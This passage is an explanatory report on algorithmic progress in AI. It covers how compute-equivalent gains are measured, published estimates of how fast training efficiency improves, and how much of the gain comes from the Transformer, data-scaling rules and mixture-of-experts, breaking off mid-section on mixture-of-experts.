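# Algorithmic progress in AI: whether published improvements compound into large capability jumps, and whether rivals' discoveries threaten a leading lab

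## What an algorithmic improvement is and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress is the part of artificial intelligence's improvement that comes from better methods rather than more hardware. For more than a decade, developers have made large AI models more capable partly by using more computation to train each one, in data centres full of specialised chips. They have also learned to get more out of each unit of computation by changing the design of the models, the training procedure and the text the models learn from. Some of these discoveries appear in research papers, while others stay inside the companies that made them.

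This report asks whether algorithmic improvements, most of which are small, accumulate fast enough to matter, whether methods that work in small experiments still work in training runs thousands of times larger, and whether a rival's discovery threatens the leading lab. People who disagree about these questions are often using the same number to mean different things, so we start with how improvements are measured.

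### Compute, loss and the scaling line

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. It predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

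In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Everything after that is post-training, in which developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the successes, which is called reinforcement learning. Pre-training used to take 90 to 99% of training computation, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. That share has since fallen, as developers put more computation into teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

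Pre-training is usually measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. These differences look small for models that differ so much, partly because text is never fully predictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, though its exact value is unknown.

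A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training grows. The version that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took as their starting point is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. E is the floor. The other two terms are the errors that remain because the model and its training text are finite, and both shrink as N and D grow. If a developer always splits the budget sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the formula reduces to something simpler: the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−a), with C the training compute. On logarithmic axes that is a straight line sloping down, and a is its steepness.

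The line is shallow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models and found a steepness of 0.093 for a current design, which means that ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the loss above the floor. A method that cuts that loss by 10% with no extra compute therefore has about the same effect as tripling the compute. Modest improvements in prediction thus correspond to the large multiples of compute that people quote.

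### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named such a multiple the "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that had been tested on unrelated benchmarks, where five extra points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with five on a reading test, so they converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. To calculate the gain, one measures the scores of two models trained on the same compute, C, one without the technique and one with it, then estimates how much compute, C′, the plain method would have needed to match the better score. The gain is C′/C.

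Another way to measure an algorithmic improvement is to fix a level of performance and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. If method A needs compute C and method B needs C/f, the gain of B over A is f.

If f = 3 and a training run uses 10^22 FLOP with the old method, the new method reaches the same model quality with about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer can save the remaining compute, or use the full 10^22 FLOP to get a model that would have taken 3 × 10^22 with the old method. Frontier labs, the developers whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability, mostly care about getting the better model. Saving compute matters more to developers trying to catch up.

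Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain over a stated baseline. In the example, the lab has 10^22 FLOP of actual compute and 3 × 10^22 of effective compute relative to method A. If it then does a training run ten times larger with the same method, and the gain is still 3, effective compute rises to 3 × 10^23. Ho and colleagues build effective compute from an "effective" number of parameters and an "effective" amount of data. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a change that makes each parameter as useful as 1.5 parameters and each token as useful as 2 tokens gives a threefold gain.

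A gain of 3 does not mean that a model is three times as capable. Davidson and colleagues point out that a gain on one benchmark also does not make a technique as useful overall as the extra compute would have been. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps it with arithmetic, whereas more compute tends to improve nearly everything it does.

### When the gain changes with scale

That example depended on the gain still being 3. On a plot of loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, a scale-invariant improvement shifts the old method's scaling line to the left by the same distance everywhere, so a single experiment at any size is enough to find the gain. Layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, seems to be scale-invariant. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that it already sped up the much smaller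 networks of 2016 and that developers still use it.

A scale-dependent improvement changes the slope, so the lines diverge and the gap between them depends on the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with round numbers. A scale-invariant method worth 2× at 10^15 FLOP is still worth 2× at 10^25, whereas a scale-dependent one might be worth 2× at 10^15 and 1,000× at 10^25.

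For this reason Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number f with a function, f(C). If both scaling lines are straight, and the old one has steepness a and the new one a larger steepness b, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. They measured a steepness of 0.067 for the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. They measured 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another. These values give an exponent of about 0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, provided the lines stay straight over that range.

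The gain can also shrink as runs grow, or the lines can cross, so that a method that looks useless in a small test is the better one in a large test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls the two types compute-independent and compute-dependent. The paper adds that the label refers to the scale at which the large benefit appears, and that researchers may well have first spotted the idea in a small experiment.

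### Four examples

Rotary positional encoding is an architectural change to how a Transformer represents word order. It rotates the internal representation of each token by an angle that depends on the token's position. Gundlach and colleagues measured its effect by ablation, which means removing or reverting one component and seeing what is lost, and found it 44% more efficient than the original scheme. Other researchers' estimates for the same change range widely, from 10% to 70%. Gundlach and colleagues expect the effect to depend on the length of the training passages.

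An optimizer is the rule for how far to move each parameter after each batch of text. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, applies one step size to all parameters. AdamW adapts the step size for each parameter separately, and in the same experiments it gave a gain of 1.67, though careful tuning of stochastic gradient descent narrows the gap.

One example of an improvement in data is the move from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, two collections of web text. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on both and found that, at 10^19 FLOP, using the newer collection helped as much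 as using 12 times the compute.

InstructGPT is an example of post-training. OpenAI trained a finished language model further on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that people preferred. This used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the model's compute-equivalent gain varied widely by task: more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and none on many more.

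### Why "algorithmic progress" usually includes data

An algorithmic improvement, in the narrow sense, is a change to the architecture, the optimizer or the training method. Most published figures for algorithmic progress also include the effect of new training text, because researchers outside the labs can see that a model released this year reaches a certain score with less compute than last year's did, but rarely whether the developer changed the code or the text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* therefore covers algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, and in a longer essay from February 2026 Epoch AI concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. The better term is "software progress", which means all gains in capability per unit of training compute, whether they come from algorithms or from data.

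Even the broad term leaves out some engineering improvements. FlashAttention, a way of organising the Transformer's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data, can make training much faster without lowering the number of operations, so the gain doesn't show up in a FLOP count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes how gains like this can be counted twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, buys more of them, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then has its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers can fairly call that a 1.5× improvement. But if the growth in compute was calculated with the new chips running at 60%, it already includes that improvement, and multiplying the two would count it twice.

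### Which performance, and better than what?

Losses are directly comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and split it into tokens the same way. The comparison is also unreliable when the training data differ, so Patel and Han instead scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different multiples.

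A more serious problem is that pre-training loss doesn't capture gains from post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), complains that it misses "at least half the picture". Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, support him. They were reported in December 2026 by the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss: 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, yet scores 137, below both o1 and o3. The step from GPT-4o to o3 was one of the larger ones of its time on the index, even though pre-training loss barely changed.

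After settling on a test, one must also choose a level of performance on it. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) gives an example from image recognition, where the time it took to halve the compute needed to reach a given score differed by up to a factor of ten depending on the score the researchers picked.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Ho asks whether one should scale the old method up until it matches the new one, or scale the new one down until it matches the old. The two approaches give the same answer when the methods' scaling lines are parallel, but not when the lines fan out. For example, the old method might perform as well at 10^22 FLOP as the new one does at 10^21, and as well at 10^24 as the new one does at 10^22. A researcher who starts from the old method's 10^22 run would then correctly report a gain of 10, while one who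 starts from the new method's 10^22 run would correctly report a gain of 100.

The choice of baseline can make algorithms appear to improve every year even when no one has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of progressively larger Transformers that are otherwise identical. All of them use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with model size. But each model is just twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same size, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero. Any yearly rate of software progress reported without a baseline could be misleading in the same way.

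Unpublished work is harder to place on these scales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Outsiders mostly lack the scaling curves behind such figures, so they can't tell from his statement whether a given 2× refers to loss or to a coding test, what size of run the lab measured it on, or whether it includes better data. A few released curves could show whether the private multipliers are larger than the published ones or are much the same improvements measured against an older baseline. Pachocki's loss values are a start, but they come from OpenAI's internal code, so no other company can yet put its own models on that scale.

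## How fast training efficiency has been improving

A compute-equivalent gain describes a single improvement, but forecasts depend more on the overall yearly rate of software progress. Nobody outside the labs can observe this rate directly, so researchers infer it from released models, using each model's release date, performance score and estimated training compute. Some fit a formula to all the models at once, while others draw a line through the models that reached each level of performance with the least training compute.

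### A formula with time in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula in 2024, starting from the scaling law in the last section, and later researchers still treat their result as the baseline. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, then let both error terms in the law shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−pT) + (B/D^β) · e^(−qT)

T is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the rates at which the errors shrink when the number of parameters and the amount of text stay the same. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the difference counts as better software in the formula. Dividing q by β gives the yearly growth in how much each token is worth, and dividing p by α gives the equivalent growth for parameters. Their sum is the growth rate of effective compute when actual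 compute is fixed.

According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8× a year, which people usually round to 3×. Gundlach and colleagues put the study's total over ten years at about 22,000×, compared with 32× for Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance roughly every two years. But the ten-year total depends heavily on the halving time. Across the confidence interval, it ranges from about 380× (halving every 14 months) to about 17 million× (halving every 5 months).

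The interval is so wide partly because later models had both better algorithms and much more compute, which makes it hard to separate statistically how much each lowered the loss. The researchers tried dozens of versions of the formula and got a wide range of rates. When they later updated the data, the central estimate stayed at about 3× a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×.

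Results from image recognition give some support to the central figure. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applied a similar method to about a hundred computer-vision models and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year. The 95% interval was again wide, from 4 to 25 months.

### Measuring what compute does first

One way to separate the effects of compute and software is to compare models that differ only in compute. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, all trained with much the same method, so comparing models within a family shows how much capability extra compute adds. Any part of the wider trend that compute can't explain must then come from software.

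Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a measure of capability that covers many tests. They gave each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and chose the numbers that best predicted 1,324 actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They then related capability to compute:

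C = k · log F + b

The estimate assumes that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of the model's software. Averaging estimates from three Meta model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) gives k = 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would have required multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

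Because k is in an exponent, modest changes to it greatly change the estimated rate. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Including the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50× a year.

The estimated rate also depends on which models researchers track. A company with a very large computing budget can have the most capable model without having the best software. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the best software (the highest b) rather than the most capable ones, the rate rose to 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

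Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated an improvement of about 3.5× a year using a different measure of capability, the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They found that time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families.

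The fit is good, but it comes from only 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models, though correcting for how each developer had balanced model size against data removed some of the flattening. If added compute really does help less at that scale, software must have contributed more to the overall trend, and 3.5× is too low. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI lists the 95% interval as 2× to 40×.

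### Lines through the cheapest models

Researchers can estimate how fast training efficiency is improving with relatively few assumptions by drawing lines through data on released models. They pick a level of performance, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones. They then plot the compute these models used against release date, with compute on a logarithmic axis, and fit a straight line. If the line drops by a factor of ten in a year, training efficiency at that level has improved by 10× a year. They repeat this at other levels and average the rates.

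In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast training efficiency improved at different capability levels, using models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten widely used benchmarks. The median rate across levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60×.

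As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40× a year, which falls between the two averages.

The rates from individual lines are much less reliable. One level gave about 2× a year and another about 30,000×, because each line was fitted to only a handful of models. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 240 million×, over a year. OpenAI probably already had the better software when xAI released Grok 4, since it is hard to believe that the whole field's software improved fivefold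 in a month.

The median is less sensitive to such pairs. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which may both have used unusually large amounts of compute for their scores. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. Ho, Denain and colleagues also drew lines as a secondary check on their formula, and got a median of about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

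Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. This measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Unlike the leader, a follower knows that the result is possible and can train on text written by the stronger model, which is a form of distillation. Progress at the frontier could therefore be much slower than 20×, and it would be a mistake to use Scher's figure to predict how much better the leader's next model will be.

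### What could be wrong with the estimates

All these methods depend on a small and uneven set of data. Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few tests can compare models over a long period. The labs have much better data, because they know how much compute each of their runs used and could retrain an old model with this year's software to see how much compute they save. A few such comparisons would probably be more informative than another fit to public data, and they could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

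A more basic problem is that the 2024 formula assumes every lab has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is plainly false, and that it matters because labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, software progress will look too slow. The formula doesn't include differences in the labs' algorithms, so it attributes too much of the improvement to the extra data and too little to time. But labs with good algorithms might instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without it. Extra data would then seem less useful than it is, and software progress would look too fast. In a simulation where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, Whitfill got an estimate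 of 16.5% when better algorithms were moderately correlated with more data, and 93% when they were equally correlated with less.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. The estimate depends on β, a constant that describes how quickly error falls as data grows. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, but about 0.04 in the study's fit. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large.

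The factor of nine divides the logarithmic growth rate, so a gain of 3× a year would become about 1.13× a year, and the total gain over ten years would fall from 59,000× to about 3.4×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data.

Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the essay for Epoch AI, but still thinks software progress is probably "several times per year", mainly because different approaches keep giving rates of that size, including the work on image recognition and the companies' own reports. Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad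 test of knowledge. Ho estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models.

Most of these methods rely on overlapping sets of models and on Epoch AI's compute estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The estimates based on model families are a better reply to Whitfill because they don't have the problem with β. Like the controlled experiments, they measure the effect of compute while the software stays the same, and they still give 3.5× and 6× a year. They rely on very few families and have other weaknesses, but a true rate near 1.13× would be hard to reconcile with them.

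The 2024 study also left out post-training. The later estimates capture some of its benefits because they use benchmark scores of finished models, but too little public data exists on post-training compute to measure its efficiency over time. Anthropic has given an informal, unexplained figure of 3× a year for post-training. Results from early reasoning models suggest that individual post-training methods can bring large gains, about 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

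Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make software seem to improve faster than it does in ordinary use. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because the models also improve at other things. Scher's estimate should be discounted more than that of the 2024 study, which measured how well models predict text.

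Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that training efficiency improves by about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a judgement rather than the output of a formula, and Ho says it might change from day to day. The lower half of the interval seems to me better supported than the upper half.

The central estimates from model families and the GPT-3 comparison are all below 10× a year. The highest figures come from catch-up lines drawn through a few models.

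### The price of using a model is a separate matter

The price of using a model and the compute needed to train it can change independently, so falling prices, often quoted as evidence of software progress, are not a direct measure of training efficiency. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would normally be efficient, using more training compute to make the model cheaper to run. Reasoning models can go the other way, because their long reasoning makes each answer cost more. Prices also depend on chip costs and the seller's profit margin.

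Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove the effects of hardware and competition. They calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025 from the number of tokens each model used and its price per token. Among models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the cost of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year.

They then kept only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, since competition should hold their price close to the cost of computation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, this lowered the rate to 4.6× a year. Adjusting for hardware, which was getting about 30% cheaper each year, lowered it further to 3.2×, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. A mathematics test gave almost the same result.

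The result depends on looking only at the best-value models. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues included every open-weight model, the adjusted rate on the science test was 0.85×, meaning a given score became slightly more expensive. They suggest that many developers were prioritizing other goals, such as speed. The 3× figure therefore describes the best-value models available at each time, and a typical model may have improved much less.

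Epoch AI's more recent figure is higher because it includes everything that affects the price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 13 a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of what it was.

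For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents. That is a fall of roughly 80× a year, much faster than the average. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, adds that prices fall by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors match it, though the study did not test this. If so, part of the 13× fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

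### What the rates add up to

The table converts halving times into yearly gains. The intervals are not all of the same kind, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 language-model study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8×–5.3× (95%) |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | Training for image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4×–8× (95%) |
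| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, from time horizons | 3.5× | 2×–40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1×–50× (across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best software | 9× | 3×–40× (across model families) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training compute | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |
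| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of use, adjusted for hardware and competition | 3.2× | 1.5×–6.8× (90%) |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of use, unadjusted | 13× | – |

These rates diverge quickly. After three years, 2× a year becomes 8×, 3× becomes 27×, and 10× becomes 1,000×. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take 1.25 × 10^25, 3.7 × 10^24 or 10^23 FLOP, respectively. Ho's 80% interval runs from 8× to 125,000× over the same period.

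The rate at which training efficiency improves affects how long a leading lab can keep its lead. A developer with a fixed training budget one hundredth the size of the leader's, but with access to every improvement as it appears, could match the leader's current model in 6.6 years if efficiency doubles each year, 4.2 years if it triples, and two years if it increases tenfold.

The leader's own progress is less sensitive to the rate, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, with their average value of k, three-year efficiency gains of 8×, 27× and 1,000× are worth about 0.35, 0.55 and 1.16 points. GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5 on that scale. So three years of software progress with no extra compute would bring somewhat more than half of that increase at the slowest rate, and about twice that increase at the fastest.

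The rate matters most in forecasts where AI speeds up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. For the rate of efficiency improvement, Tadepalli combined four published estimates into a central value of 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight went to the price-based estimate of about 3×, because the model depends on the cost of running AI systems that do research.

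Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates accelerated, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Ho's best guess for training efficiency, 10× a year, is above the top of Tadepalli's range. If efficiency in running models improved that fast too, the outcomes of most of the simulations would change.

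## What the gains are made of: new algorithms, better data and larger scale

If training efficiency improves by 10× a year, models released six years apart should differ in efficiency by a factor of a million. In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho applies this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released almost six years later. Both are Transformers, but DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, a different way of representing word order and a different form of attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens. It is hard to see how a few changes like these could make training a million times more efficient.

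Ho thinks much of the gap comes from training data, which is far better than it was in 2019, and from a few older inventions that have become more valuable as training runs have grown. Fits to released models can't easily separate these effects from those of new algorithms, so researchers have to train models themselves and change one ingredient at a time.

### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side and published a revised analysis in November 2026. Their LSTM follows a recipe from just before the Transformer appeared. Their Retro Transformer approximates the original 2017 design, and their Modern Transformer differs from the Retro version in four components, including how it represents word order and where it normalizes the numbers passing through the network.

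The models were tiny compared with frontier models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to about 20 million. The researchers trained every model on the same web text and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each design.

Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer greatly improved how well loss scales with compute, and years of later refinements to the Transformer added little. For each design, a straight line was fitted on logarithmic axes to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, after subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9. The slope was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the Modern Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's loss above the floor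 and about 19% of either Transformer's.

The Transformer's advantage thus depends on scale. The Modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating these trends to the compute that leading models used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77×. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 a single advantage for all scales, somewhere between 3× and 46×.

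The second scale-dependent change in the analysis corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it.

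Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction instead of training models to measure it. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss is right and worked out the loss a developer would get by following the older rule. With 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's formula, the best use of the same compute is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, and a developer following the formula could match the older rule's loss with 3.4 times less compute. This advantage grows from about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP to about 18× at 10^24.

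### Where the total comes from

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360× at the compute scale of leading 2023 models. The switch to the Transformer contributes 352×, the rebalancing of model size against data 3.7×, and everything else they included 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, it is fairest to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives the Transformer 72% and the rebalancing 16%, a combined 88%. Most of the remaining 12% is an allowance of about 2× for mixture-of-experts, which the researchers took from earlier studies.

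The paper set out to explain the 22,000× improvement that the 2024 study implied. The revised total leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. That could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions that nobody tested. Fogelson, a co-author, has said in an online discussion that the team doesn't claim that data must fill the gap or that it explains the wider rise in capabilities.

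Much of the commentary on the paper uses figures from its first version, which put the total for 2023 at 6,930× and left a gap of only 3.2×. Epoch AI's essay and the notes by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, both predate the revision and give the Transformer's measured advantage as about 6× rising to 26× or 28×. The revision halved the total but hardly altered the share due to the two scale-dependent changes.

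### How far to trust the lines

Nobody has trained an LSTM with nearly as much compute as a 2023 frontier model. The LSTM experiments stop at around 10^17 FLOP, and any estimate beyond that assumes that both lines stay straight. Ho describes the first version as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and adds that the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales.

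The lines fit the small runs very closely, but a small error in slope becomes a large error in the prediction when the lines are extended over so many tenfold steps. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the 2023 total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the slope, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more informative because the second method also changes the predictions at scales where the researchers had measurements.

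Tuning is another source of doubt. LSTMs of the 2010s usually used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small collection of text. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM line, getting the same reduction by only adding compute would take about eight times as much. Other untested settings might matter as much as dropout, and researchers have published very little on how to scale LSTMs. The Transformer's slope is better established, since a separate study with similar methods found values from 0.092 to 0.106.

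The rise from 7.9× to 29× doesn't depend on extrapolation, and it is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The 3,360× estimate is much less certain, and the experiments are also consistent with a few hundred× or tens of thousands×. But the Transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most of the total in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Progress compared with what?

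The total gain measured against an LSTM is a poor guide to how much researchers have invented recently, as Gundlach and colleagues showed with a series of ever larger Transformers. The series' gain over an LSTM grew 63% a year, entirely because they assumed that developers kept increasing training compute. There was no growth when the series was measured against a dense Transformer, which uses every parameter on every token.

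They also compared the same series with Transformers that followed Kaplan's rule. In this comparison, the growth rate changes over time because the gap between the two rules narrows and then widens as scale increases.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the well-known halving time of eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on the essay doubts this because the 2024 study includes many Transformers released after 2018, at different times and with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress among them. The objection is right in principle, but the study had trouble separating the effects of compute and release date, so it could have attributed some of the Transformer's growing advantage to new algorithms.

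### Mixture-of-experts gains also grow

The zero in that example depends on mixture-of-experts giving the same 2× gain at every scale. In a dense Transformer, each token passes through large feed-forward layers that do most of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these layers with many networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then hold many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

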